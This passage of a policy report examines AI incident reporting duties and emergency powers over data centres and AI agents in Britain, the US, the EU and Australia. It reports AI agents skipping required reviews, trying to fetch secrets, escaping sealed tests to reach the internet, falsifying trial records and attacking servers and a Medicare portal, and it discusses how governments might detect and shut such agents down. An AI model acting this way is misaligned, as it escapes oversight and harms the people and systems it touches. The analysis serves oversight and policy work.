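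The MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled amendments along these lines, and the Conservative Ben Spencer moved them in committee in February. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would give one source of risk undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). Spencer withdrew the amendments. Narayan's argument is reasonable when applied to what should trigger a report, but weaker when applied to what the report should contain. A question on the form about whether AI was involved would take operators very little effort to answer, and without it the NCSC may struggle even to count the cases.

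On 19 October, after the summer's break-ins, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with consultation and further regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. It also promised to look at how companies could identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that there was no timetable and that the duty might cover only the victims, not the AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

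The security firm HelmGuard monitored its own AI agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Its defences stopped that attempt. Jack Miller, the firm's technology chief, points out in *Cyber security* that the attempt caused no incident, so under the bill a company would report it voluntarily or not at all. He calls near misses "the early warning", though his firm would probably gain from more monitoring.

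OpenAI's timeline is better evidence for that view. The company saw agents reach the internet in late May and had another warning on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. A duty to report near misses could have given officials two to six weeks' notice. But it would have worked only if OpenAI had recognised the warnings, and its staff let the run continue. A company that thinks an event is harmless enough to let a run continue will probably also think it too trivial to report, unless the law defines exactly which events count.

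Opponents worry about that vagueness and about the burden. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting "could have had" from the data-centre definition and limiting "incident" to events likely to do harm, rather than those capable of it, according to the UK Parliament's list. Almost any fault is capable of doing harm. The government has yet to set the thresholds for a "significant" impact, and in September it widened the information that other providers must consider when deciding whether to report, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). PauseAI UK's wording is also vague, because a waterworks can hardly know whether a failure is new to its whole sector. The group therefore suggests that regulators keep a register of known failures and that operators report if in doubt.

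The cost would be hardest on small firms. One MP told the Commons that extra cyber duties could force many businesses to hire more staff, and had earlier suggested exempting most companies with a turnover below £25 million, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. This is a fair objection to making every business that uses an AI agent report the agent's unusual behaviour, but a weak one to a duty that covers only the few companies building frontier models.

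Even so few companies could send so many reports that officials would soon stop reading them carefully. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four serious incidents. If its software had flagged one transcript in a million as a near miss, Anthropic alone would have sent 481 reports, more than the 337 cases in which the NCSC gave support in the year to August 2026.

A short list of specific events would avoid most of this. For example, a developer could have to report within a day that an agent had reached the internet from a sealed test, used a password nobody gave it or switched off its own monitoring. Less serious anomalies could go into a monthly summary. Such a list would have covered what OpenAI saw in May, and it would leave an on-call engineer less room to judge an event too optimistically. But it would miss kinds of failure nobody had thought to list, which are the ones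 PauseAI UK worries about most.

### What no report would reveal

Companies can report a breach only after they notice it, so when detection takes months, it matters little whether the law gives them 24 or 72 hours to do so. British organisations that did not use AI or automation in their security took an average of 168 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to IBM figures cited by Mondaq.

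The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that looks less carefully has less to report. Anthropic searched its old records, found incidents and got bad publicity. A company that never searched would have found nothing and avoided the publicity. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to monitor. The British bill's security duties could include one for data centres, but operators can monitor their cooling and doors much more easily than what their customers' AI agents are doing. The new clause on AI incidents refers to a "loss of oversight or control", and Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had.

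A company that checks for incidents may still find a false record, as the trial falsifications by OpenAI's agents suggest, and unknowingly send officials an inaccurate report. If a model's accuracy declines slowly, there may be no moment when the operator becomes aware of an incident.

If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the first warning has to come from a victim who notices the attack, and the victim will probably not report that AI was involved.

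## What emergency powers do governments already have over data centres and AI?

Suppose a victim does notice an attack and reports it at once. At 2 a.m., engineers at a water company with 250,000 connections find that somebody is changing the settings on their pumps and chemical dosing, and changing them again whenever staff correct them. They switch to manual control, which keeps the water safe but leaves part of a city with low pressure. The commands come from a data centre in the same country, where an unknown customer is running an AI agent on servers rented from a cloud company.

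The cloud company could suspend the account in minutes, but it hesitates because the customer's password may have been stolen, the customer may be running something important under the same account, and the customer may sue if the company is wrong. By 4 a.m. the government wants the customer's name and wants the agent stopped.

Ordinary law may be enough. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer that is attacking others, the water company can disconnect its control network, and a judge can often grant an injunction overnight. Emergency powers matter when these measures fail or take too long. Legislators wrote most of these powers before AI agents existed, so while some clearly apply, others would need a court to interpret them broadly.

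### Britain: regulations written overnight

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary law. Normally the King makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on their advice. If arranging the Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister, such as the prime minister or a secretary of state, can make the regulations alone.

The minister must first be satisfied that an emergency is happening or about to happen, meaning an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the country or one of its regions. The Act lists disruption of a water supply as a harm to human welfare, whatever its cause, so the definition covers disruption caused by AI. A few hours of low pressure may not threaten "serious damage", but tampering with the chemicals probably would.

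New rules must also be urgent and necessary, and existing legislation must be too slow or possibly too weak. This last condition is probably met. For example, under the Water Industry Act 1991 ministers can direct a water company in a civil emergency, but not the cloud company hosting its attacker.

Emergency regulations under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They could require the cloud company to name its customer, suspend the account and keep the records. They could also let officials disconnect the servers, since the Act expressly allows the confiscation or destruction of property. The Act requires the minister to be satisfied that the regulations are appropriate, in "due proportion" to the emergency and compatible with human rights, and courts can strike them down.

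Ministers could use these powers without a waiting period, but government lawyers would have to write regulations for the case unless they had a draft ready. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. A company that disobeys them risks only a minor criminal conviction. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new Act, so they would probably be reluctant to use them for one water company. The cyber bill would give them a narrower power to direct regulated companies.

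### The United States: strong powers for other purposes

American emergency powers are spread across laws on war production, sanctions, telecommunications and electricity. Five could be relevant to the water company's case: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, section 215A of the Federal Power Act, and the emergency directives that CISA issues on behalf of the homeland security secretary.

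| Power | Who uses it | What they must show first | What the text plainly allows | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president, through departments | A need related to national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Putting certain orders ahead of other customers'; allocating materials, services and facilities | Hours to days | Courts; Congress must keep renewing the main powers |
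| IEEPA | The president, usually through the Treasury | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad | Freezing foreigners' property and banning dealings with them | The same day, if the emergency is already declared | Courts; Congress can end the emergency by law |
| Section 706, wire communications | The president | A proclaimed state or threat of war | Closing or taking over communications facilities | As soon as the president signs | Congress can set an end date; courts can settle compensation |
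| Section 215A | The energy secretary, after a written finding by the president | An attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | Emergency measures to protect or restore the grid | No notice or hearing needed; 15 days, renewable | Courts |
| CISA emergency directives | The homeland security secretary, through CISA | A known or reasonably suspected threat to federal systems | Telling civilian federal agencies to repair or disconnect systems | Hours | Mostly inside government, with reports to Congress |

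Under the Defense Production Act, the government could give the water company priority for a security firm's staff or for clean servers. This would help with recovery, but the Act does not plainly allow the government to order a company to stop serving a customer. A lawyer could argue that the power to allocate "services" and "facilities" includes allocating them away from an attacker. But Congress wrote that power mainly to deal with shortages, and in 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

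The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power is meant for studying what industry can produce, so using it to identify a single cloud customer in an emergency would be hard to justify.

IEEPA fits well if the customer is foreign. A national emergency over foreign cyberattacks has been in force since 2015, so the Treasury could put the customer on its sanctions list, and the cloud company would have to stop serving it that day. But the Treasury needs the customer's name, which the government lacks. If the agent belongs to a start-up in Ohio, the government can't use IEEPA. A January 2021 executive order required the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check their foreign customers'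 identities, and the department published draft rules three years later.

### Could the president close a data centre under section 706?

Section 706 comes closest to an off switch for the internet. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, lets the president close any "facility or station for wire communication" or have a government department take it over, with compensation. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer, calls the provision "rarely (if ever) invoked".

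The president must proclaim a state or threat of war before using this power. One AI agent in a water company's pumps is not a war unless a foreign state is behind it, and officials may not know for days whether one is. The power's history also favours a narrow reading. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (Bulwinkle, 1941) presented it to the House of Representatives as a power for "time of war or threatened war". Congress enacted it the following month.

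It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as a wire facility. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to transmission, so routers and cables probably count. The chips that run the agent are a harder case, because they compute rather than transmit. Closing the routers would disconnect the agent from the pumps, but it would also cut off every other customer in the building.

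A separate part of section 706, which covers radio, has a much wider trigger that includes "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". A contaminated water supply might meet that test. But this part lets the president close only radio stations and any device that could guide navigation from more than five miles away, which excludes servers. The president might be able to close the radio links between a control room and its remote pumps, but the water company could switch those links off itself.

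A large company might disobey even a valid order because the fine is small. According to govinfo, Congress set the maximum fine for a company at $5,000 in 1951. That limit doesn't apply if the company intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Individuals face up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they had that intent.

### Water, power and federal computers

The grid-emergency power would not help a water company, but if the agent moved on to the electricity grid, the energy secretary could use it to give orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical grid equipment. A lawyer might argue that a large data centre is a user. The Energy Department also has an older power over electricity shortages, which it used during a winter storm in January 2026 to let grid operators call on data centres' backup generators.

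CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies. In December 2020 it ordered them to disconnect SolarWinds network software that Russian spies had compromised. If agencies used the same cloud as the attacker, CISA could tell them to stop using it for the night, but the attacker would still be on it. CISA can advise the water company and the cloud company but cannot give either an order.

The Safe Drinking Water Act may fit better than any of the five. It lets the Environmental Protection Agency act against a terrorist attack or other intentional act designed to disrupt safe drinking water. If the threat to health is imminent and substantial, and state and local authorities have failed to act, the agency can issue whatever orders are necessary to protect people's health. The Act does not limit these orders to water companies, so the agency could argue that it may order a cloud company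 to suspend an account. Its case would be weaker if nobody intended the attack, as in a loss of control.

The government can also enter private computers with a judge's warrant. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of American organisations' email servers. If an unknown customer inside the United States launches an attack, a warrant is probably better than any of the emergency powers, provided prosecutors can find a judge and describe the right machines.

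### The European Union: a power over models, not servers

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written for AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself. A developer that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, but it can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

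The Commission normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this if the matter is urgent. The larger problem is that the power applies to the developer, while the water company needs help from the cloud company. A recall could take the model away from everyone in the EU who uses it, including hospitals. If the attacker had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer could not switch off that copy.

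National cyber authorities may be more useful. Under the NIS2 directive, member states must let them issue binding instructions, with deadlines, to large cloud and data-centre companies to prevent or remedy an incident. The authorities can skip the usual hearing if it would impede an immediate response. But these powers mainly concern incidents at the company receiving the instruction, so lawyers could dispute whether they cover a cloud that is working normally while a customer uses it to attack somebody else.

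The right authority may also be in another country. NIS2 puts a cloud company under the jurisdiction of the member state where it has its main EU establishment, which for an American company is often Ireland. Officials in Germany might therefore need Irish help to stop an AI agent running in Frankfurt.

### Australia: whom the law reaches

Australia's law comes closest to covering the whole scenario. Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* lets the government demand information from companies, give them orders and, as a last resort, act directly on their computers. *Government Assistance*, the official guidance from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), says the powers are for incidents that seriously threaten the national interest.

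The Act counts a water system as critical if one utility runs it and it serves at least 100,000 water or sewerage connections. The company in the scenario qualifies, but a small town's supplier would qualify only if the minister had designated it as critical, which the Act allows the minister to do privately.

The data centre would count as critical only if it were used mainly to handle important business data for governments or critical infrastructure operators, and its owner knew this, so a general-purpose cloud might not qualify. But once an incident affects one critical asset, the minister can authorise orders about any other asset in a critical sector, and commercial data storage and processing is one of those sectors. The minister could therefore authorise orders about the cloud company's servers, even though they are the source of the attack and not its target.

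Before authorising any action, the Minister for Home Affairs must be satisfied that the incident affects a critical asset and that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no other federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a "practical and effective response". As in Britain, low pressure in one city might not be serious enough. The minister does not have to assess the seriousness of the risk if the government has already declared a national emergency that covers the incident.

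### Ask, order, step in

The mildest power is an information-gathering direction. The department's secretary, its most senior official, can require the cloud company to hand over information that would help decide whether to use the Act's other powers. This could include the customer's name, the logs and the location of other machines on the account. The secretary can do this even if the company has done nothing wrong, but cannot use the direction to bypass the laws that protect private communications.

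An action direction orders a company to do something or stop doing it, such as serving the customer. The minister must be satisfied that the company is "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps", and that the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. A company that hesitates is a borderline case. If it is still checking at 4 a.m. whether somebody stole its customer's password, it may be taking reasonable steps, but that would be hard to defend a few hours later.

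Breaking an action direction is a crime, punishable by a fine or, for an individual, up to two years in prison. Customers cannot sue a company for damages over what it does in good faith to comply. This protection may matter more to a hesitant company than the threat of punishment, since a company that wants to suspend the account but fears a lawsuit might welcome an order.

If an order would not work, the secretary can send an intervention request to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree to the use of this step-in power, and all the companies involved, taken together, must be unwilling or unable to respond properly. So if the landlord is ready to disconnect the right servers safely, ASD probably cannot step in just because the cloud company refuses.

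ASD's staff can then examine and alter computers, install software to analyse them, copy or delete data and programs, and disconnect or remove machines. They can demand help from the company and enter its premises, but not anyone's home. Police can use reasonable force against property but not against people. Neither ASD nor a company under orders can hack back at whoever is responsible. ASD could work on the water company's computers as well as the cloud company's if the minister authorises both.

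If the government steps in, it risks disconnecting thousands of customers by mistake, because outside engineers do not know how a particular cloud works. The minister must weigh how stepping in would affect the system, but at short notice probably only the cloud company would know.

### How fast, and who checks?

The minister must normally show the company a draft of an action direction or intervention request and allow 24 hours for comment, but can skip this step if the delay would defeat the purpose. The application, the authorisation and the order can all be made orally, with a written record made within 48 hours. If everyone involved can be reached in time, the government could in principle order the account suspended before 5 a.m.

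The minister must make the decision personally. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another. It must name each company that receives an action direction and cannot just cover "all cloud companies", so if the agent copied itself to 30 hosts, officials would have to identify all 30.

An older, much slower power in section 32 of the Act lets the minister direct a company to reduce a security risk before anything has happened. The minister must first obtain an adverse security assessment of the company and try to negotiate in good faith. The company and the state government then usually get 28 days to comment, although the minister can shorten this in an emergency.

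Most checks on Part 3A apply after the government has used it. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, receives each authorisation within 48 hours. ASD must report within three months on what it did and how well it worked, and Parliament's intelligence committee receives a description of every direction and request. The law firm Lander & Rogers says companies cannot challenge these decisions under Australia's main judicial review statute. They could still go to the High Court, which has constitutional power to review ministers' decisions, but probably not before the order took effect.

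CISC's guidance gives no figures on how often ministers have used these powers, but refers readers to the minister's annual reports to Parliament, which must include statistics. Details of a particular case may stay secret, because the Act makes it a crime to disclose protected information without authority. The government has not used a related power to require operators of the most important systems to report technical data or install monitoring software. The Department of Home Affairs' consultation paper *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposes repealing that power on the grounds that it is difficult to operate.

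### When no person did it

The Australian Act has a gap for AI agents that act on their own. ASD can step in only during a "cyber security incident", which requires unauthorised access to, changes to or interference with a computer. Under the Act, access is unauthorised when the person who causes it is not entitled to do so. The Act therefore apparently requires a person to have caused the access, even if nobody can identify them.

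The definition clearly covers a case where a criminal told the agent to attack the pumps. If a developer gave the agent a harmless task and it broke in anyway, as OpenAI's agent did at the Medicare portal, lawyers could argue about whether any person caused the access. The Department of Home Affairs accepts that the definition may create uncertainty in cases like these. It also sees a problem when an AI system that an operator has authorised, such as a water company's own agent, becomes "materially uncontrolled".

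The department has proposed changing the definition to include both kinds of case while still excluding ordinary software faults and model errors. Consultation closed on 31 July 2026. The uncertainty does not affect information-gathering and action directions, which require only an "incident" of any kind. The government could therefore order the cloud company to stop the agent even if lawyers disagreed about whether ASD could do so.

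The Medicare breach also showed that Part 3A may not cover government portals at all, because the Act does not treat assets owned by the federal government as critical infrastructure unless a minister adds them.

Australians disagree about whether the Act goes too far or not far enough. Slay (2026), in *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, found that most respondents thought the Act was not equipped for emerging threats, including AI-enabled attacks, and many saw it as too reactive and too slow. Slay suggested examining powers to intervene earlier, and the government accepted the review's recommendations in principle. The review is good evidence of what the industry thinks, but not of how the emergency powers would work in practice.

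The Australian Institute of Company Directors accepted ministerial directions as a last resort in exceptional cases, but objected that the government had not made the case for expanding "unfettered" powers (submission summarised in AICD, 2026). Its objection was to the slower, preventive directions, not to Part 3A. A minister who issues directions before an attack has less evidence of danger and more time to consult than one responding to an attack.

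### Which parts of the scenario are covered?

| What the government needs | Britain | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's name | Yes, through emergency regulations | Through a court; no emergency power clearly fits an unknown customer | Arguably, from the cloud company under NIS2 | Yes |
| An order to suspend the account | Yes, if the threat is serious enough | Yes if the customer is foreign and known; otherwise arguable under drinking-water law | Arguably, under NIS2 | Yes, once the company is unwilling or unable to act |
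| Officials who can do it themselves | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | With a judge's warrant, or after a proclaimed threat of war | Not under the AI Act; depends on national law | Yes, but uncertain if no person caused the attack |
| Action against the model everywhere in the country | Possible, but hard to justify as proportionate | No clear power | Yes, through the developer, but not for copies of open-weight models | Only through companies that officials can name |

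Britain and Australia can both deal with most of the scenario if the harm is serious enough. Australia could act sooner because its powers are already written, while British ministers would have to write the rules first. The United States has the largest gap, in its powers over attacks from inside the country by an unknown or American customer. The EU can act against a model, but its powers over the servers running a copy are less certain.

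A milder attack might not meet the severity test in Britain or Australia. If the agent only disrupted the water company's billing, for example, the government would probably have to rely on persuasion and the ordinary courts. Even with clear powers, it would need the cloud company's staff to find the right account among thousands.

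## What has Britain proposed for AI emergencies?

If an attack happened now, British ministers would have to write emergency regulations before they could order a cloud company to stop it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, could give them powers in advance. It would also make data centres report incidents. The bill contains a power to give companies security directions and a clause on investigating AI agents, which the House of Lords agreed on 26 October 2026. A group of MPs has also tried, so far without success, to add a power to shut down data centres and AI systems.

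### Security directions to companies

Part 4 of the bill would let the secretary of state, the minister in charge, give directions to regulated bodies in the interests of national security. A direction could, for example, require a company to disable or modify equipment. The power was in clause 43 when the government introduced the bill in November 2025. The regulated bodies are operators of essential services, digital services, firms that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of a Commons debate in June, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Essential services would include data centres above the bill's thresholds.

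If an AI agent were changing the settings on a water company's pumps, ministers could direct the data centre to disconnect the servers running the agent, or direct the water company to cut the link to the pumps. They would not have to show that AI was involved, which would help if nobody yet knew whether the cause was a person, an agent or a faulty update.

The power has gaps. An AI developer that only rents machines may not be a regulated company, so ministers might have to go through its landlord or cloud company. Lawyers could dispute whether the power covers a data centre that is working normally while a tenant uses it to attack somebody else. An attack on the water company's billing might also fall outside the power, because it would be unlikely to threaten national security.

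In committee, the Conservative Ben Spencer was more concerned about secrecy. He asked on 10 February whether Parliament could scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered "Yes" and later sent a letter on the point. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable during an emergency, because attackers could learn what officials know from a published order. That reason is much weaker a year later, and people outside government cannot judge whether the minister needed to give an order they cannot read.

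The government has since asked for more powers of this kind, proposing 64 amendments in the Lords. According to Mondaq, Lord Holmes said these would set up a parallel regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts. Such powers might keep a dangerous supplier out of a data centre, but they would be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

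### Sobel's shutdown clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, wanted a power specifically for AI. He worked on new clause 12 with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause would not itself have created a "kill switch". It would have allowed ministers to make regulations that created one, and it did not oblige them to. Under those regulations, the secretary of state could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system there, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

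- There was a security or operational compromise of a network or information system that the bill protects.
- An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the compromise or contributed to it. The clause defined this as a system made available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to essential services.
- The compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic" covered less severe events than the word suggests. A reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services would have been enough, so losing hospital computers across a region for a day might have qualified. Significant damage to national security would also have counted, as would severe, large-scale harm to human life.

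The regulations would have required data centres that train or run AI to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, set up a secure channel for receiving one and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen. Breaking these rules would have been an offence, though the clause set no penalty. If officials reasonably believed that a company had committed the offence or might be about to, the regulations could have let them close its premises or turn off its systems.

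The preparation is the most useful part of the clause. The Civil Contingencies Act already lets ministers make very wide regulations overnight, so Sobel exaggerated when he told MPs on 2 June that Britain is "helpless to act" in an AI emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026). But installing a secure line and teaching the night shift which servers they can safely turn off take longer, so they have to be done in advance. Exercises would help even if ministers gave the order under some other law.

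### Parliament and the High Court

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have had to report to Parliament on the order and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. But Parliament would not have had to approve the order, and the clause set no date on which the order would lapse. The Civil Contingencies Act has stronger safeguards in both respects.

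The clause also made no exception for secret information. A minister who shut down a data centre because of secret intelligence about a foreign state would have had to publish the reasons a week later, and might have hesitated to act. Sobel's clause could have dealt with this problem by sending sensitive material to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. Westminster Brief records that another amendment in the same debate, on cyber threats from foreign powers, took this approach.

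The High Court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled what the government required, added requirements or ordered compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a decision in court. But the proposal's text required officials to give notice only of action they had already taken, and the right to go to the High Court applied only to the enforcement powers, for example when officials had closed a building because they suspected an offence.

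A data centre that obeyed a shutdown order at once would have had no special remedy and no express right to compensation, though the regulations could have added these. It could still have sought judicial review, in which judges decide whether a minister acted lawfully. As drafted, the clause offered more to a company suspected of breaking the rules than to one that cooperated, which is a poor incentive when the government wants companies to act within minutes.

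Opponents of wide ministerial discretion could also cite the enforcement powers. Missing an emergency exercise required by the regulations would have been an offence, so officials could, in principle, have closed a data centre because they thought it was about to miss one, even if there was no emergency. A court would probably have reversed such a disproportionate closure, but only after the data centre's customers had lost their service.

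### Could ministers have stopped a model in training?

Sobel said ministers could use the clause if there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". He said it covered AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) in British data centres. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, similarly said the clause would help if the government had reason to believe somebody was developing such AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly.

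Both men were mostly right about cyberattacks. The minister could have acted once a catastrophe was reasonably likely. But a compromise had to have occurred already, which makes the claim about development hard to support.

Suppose a developer is training a model near Manchester, and its tests suggest that the model could escape and attack the electricity grid. The model has not compromised anything yet, and nobody outside the company can use it. The minister would apparently have had no grounds for a shutdown order, however good the evidence.

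If the model then broke out and attacked the grid, there would be a compromise, but the model would still be unreleased. Government lawyers would have to argue that the developer's own staff were "a substantial number of individuals". That argument might work for a company with thousands of employees in Britain but probably not for a small one. The problem is plausible, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Even if they had run in Britain and done catastrophic damage, ministers could have had trouble using the clause against them.

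The clause refers to superintelligent AI only in a reporting requirement. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of AI that can escape human oversight and "upend international stability". ControlAI presents this wording as a definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in any law. The wording is at most a loose description, and it would not have given ministers power over anyone.

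Training sites would still have had to install equipment and hold exercises. Officials could have closed a site that ignored those duties, but they could not have used that power against a dangerous model in a data centre that followed the rules.

A clause that did what Sobel described would have been easy to draft. It could have covered an imminent compromise and dropped the condition that the public or essential services must already have access to the AI system. The minister could then have shut down a company that had harmed nobody, based on a prediction about what its model might do. Supporters can reasonably say that waiting for harm makes no sense if the harm could be irreversible. Opponents can reply that experts disagree about such predictions, and that a mistaken shutdown could ruin a company. The clause as written was easier to defend as emergency law, but it would have given ministers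 little power to address the danger its sponsors described.

### What became of the shutdown power?

MPs debated new clause 12 and more than a dozen other new clauses on 16 June. The government had not endorsed new clause 12, according to Computer Weekly, and amendments had little chance that day without government support. MPs rejected an amendment on digital sovereignty (Britain's control over the technology it depends on) by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords the next day without a shutdown power.

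Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in September and called it a "vital safety net", according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The title refers to an industry objection that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. The Lords were then examining the bill in Grand Committee, where peers debate amendments but do not vote on them, so the government can block any it opposes. As far as is known, the bill still contains no shutdown power.

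The government had already shown its reluctance to single out AI in February, when Narayan resisted the amendments on reporting AI incidents. He said the government was dealing with AI risks "primarily at the point of use" and through the AI Security Institute, according to TheyWorkForYou. Under this approach, a hospital's use of AI, for example, falls mainly under the rules and regulators that already apply to hospitals.

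Narayan's argument was about reporting, but it is also a good argument for this approach in an emergency. Under Sobel's clause, a minister would have had to believe that AI had contributed to the compromise. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, the prime minister took about four days to say that AI tools appeared to have been involved. A minister with a general power over networks and equipment can act without first deciding whether AI was involved.

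The approach is weaker against agents that no customer is using, such as those that escaped from OpenAI's tests, because no regulator of hospitals or banks would have been supervising them. A general power also does not require anyone to rehearse a shutdown unless ministers add that duty separately.

In June, several MPs warned that imported buses and internet-connected devices might contain kill switches that China could use, according to Westminster Brief. This is another reason for caution, because Britain would have to protect any shutdown equipment in its own data centres from the same attackers.

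### The AI-agent clause

The Commons had finished its main work on the bill about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Miller writes that many people see the attack as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. Lord Tarassenko also proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, which Mondaq links to the same attack. About 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter warning that AI-orchestrated attacks would spread within months.

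On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It also said the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than those governments usually plan for. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The announcement's main measures did not include a shutdown power.

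A week later the government tabled its clause on AI agents, and the Lords agreed it a week after that. Miller describes it as a power to collect information about incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broader powers, under which ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, and could impose sanctions on those that refused.

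Both descriptions may prove accurate, because ministers will define the key terms in later regulations, after consulting industry. Until then, companies cannot know exactly which systems count as agents, what counts as losing control of one, or which firms will have to answer questions.

The clause would mainly be useful for finding out what happened and preventing a repeat. It would not give ministers a way to stop an agent. The case for the clause is fairly strong, because most of what the public knows about escaped agents comes from companies that chose to disclose it. Even METR's investigators could examine only the dates that OpenAI chose. Inspectors with legal powers could presumably have asked for more, and could have questioned a company that had disclosed nothing.

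Even so, the wording that Miller quotes may leave out a large class of attacks. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital and it obeys, the criminal has not lost control of it. Whether the developer or cloud company has lost oversight is debatable. The analysis below applies the directions power, Sobel's clause and the AI-agent clause to some likely cases in a British data centre, based on a plain reading of the wording known so far.

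| Case | Security direction | Sobel's shutdown clause | AI-agent clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a popular AI agent to cut off a city's water | Probably, if national security is at stake | Yes, once ministers had made the regulations | Unclear, because the criminal may be in full control |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test and disables hospital computers in a whole region | Probably, if national security is at stake | Doubtful, because few people have access to the model | Probably, for an investigation |
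| Tests suggest that a model in training could attack the grid, but it has not done so | Arguable | No, because there is no compromise yet | Probably not, because there is no incident |
| An update makes a hosted model misjudge electricity demand and causes a large blackout | Arguable, because nobody attacked anything | Probably, if the failure counts as an operational compromise | Only if the model counts as an agent |

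A model in training is the hardest case for all of them. If British ministers were seriously worried about one, they would probably have to persuade its developer to pause, or try to show under the Civil Contingencies Act that an emergency was about to happen.

### Too broad or too narrow?

The clause has drawn opposite complaints because its terms are undefined. Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried that it might miss the AI companies, while Smith fears that it could cover them anywhere in the world. She argues that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, even an open-weight one, the developer could count as a critical supplier. A foreign developer that had sold nothing in Britain could then face British demands because somebody had downloaded its model.

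Smith's best argument is that more regulation could worsen delays in Britain's access to new AI models. Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models, so its defenders need the newest foreign ones to find flaws before attackers do, as researchers did with PHP. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

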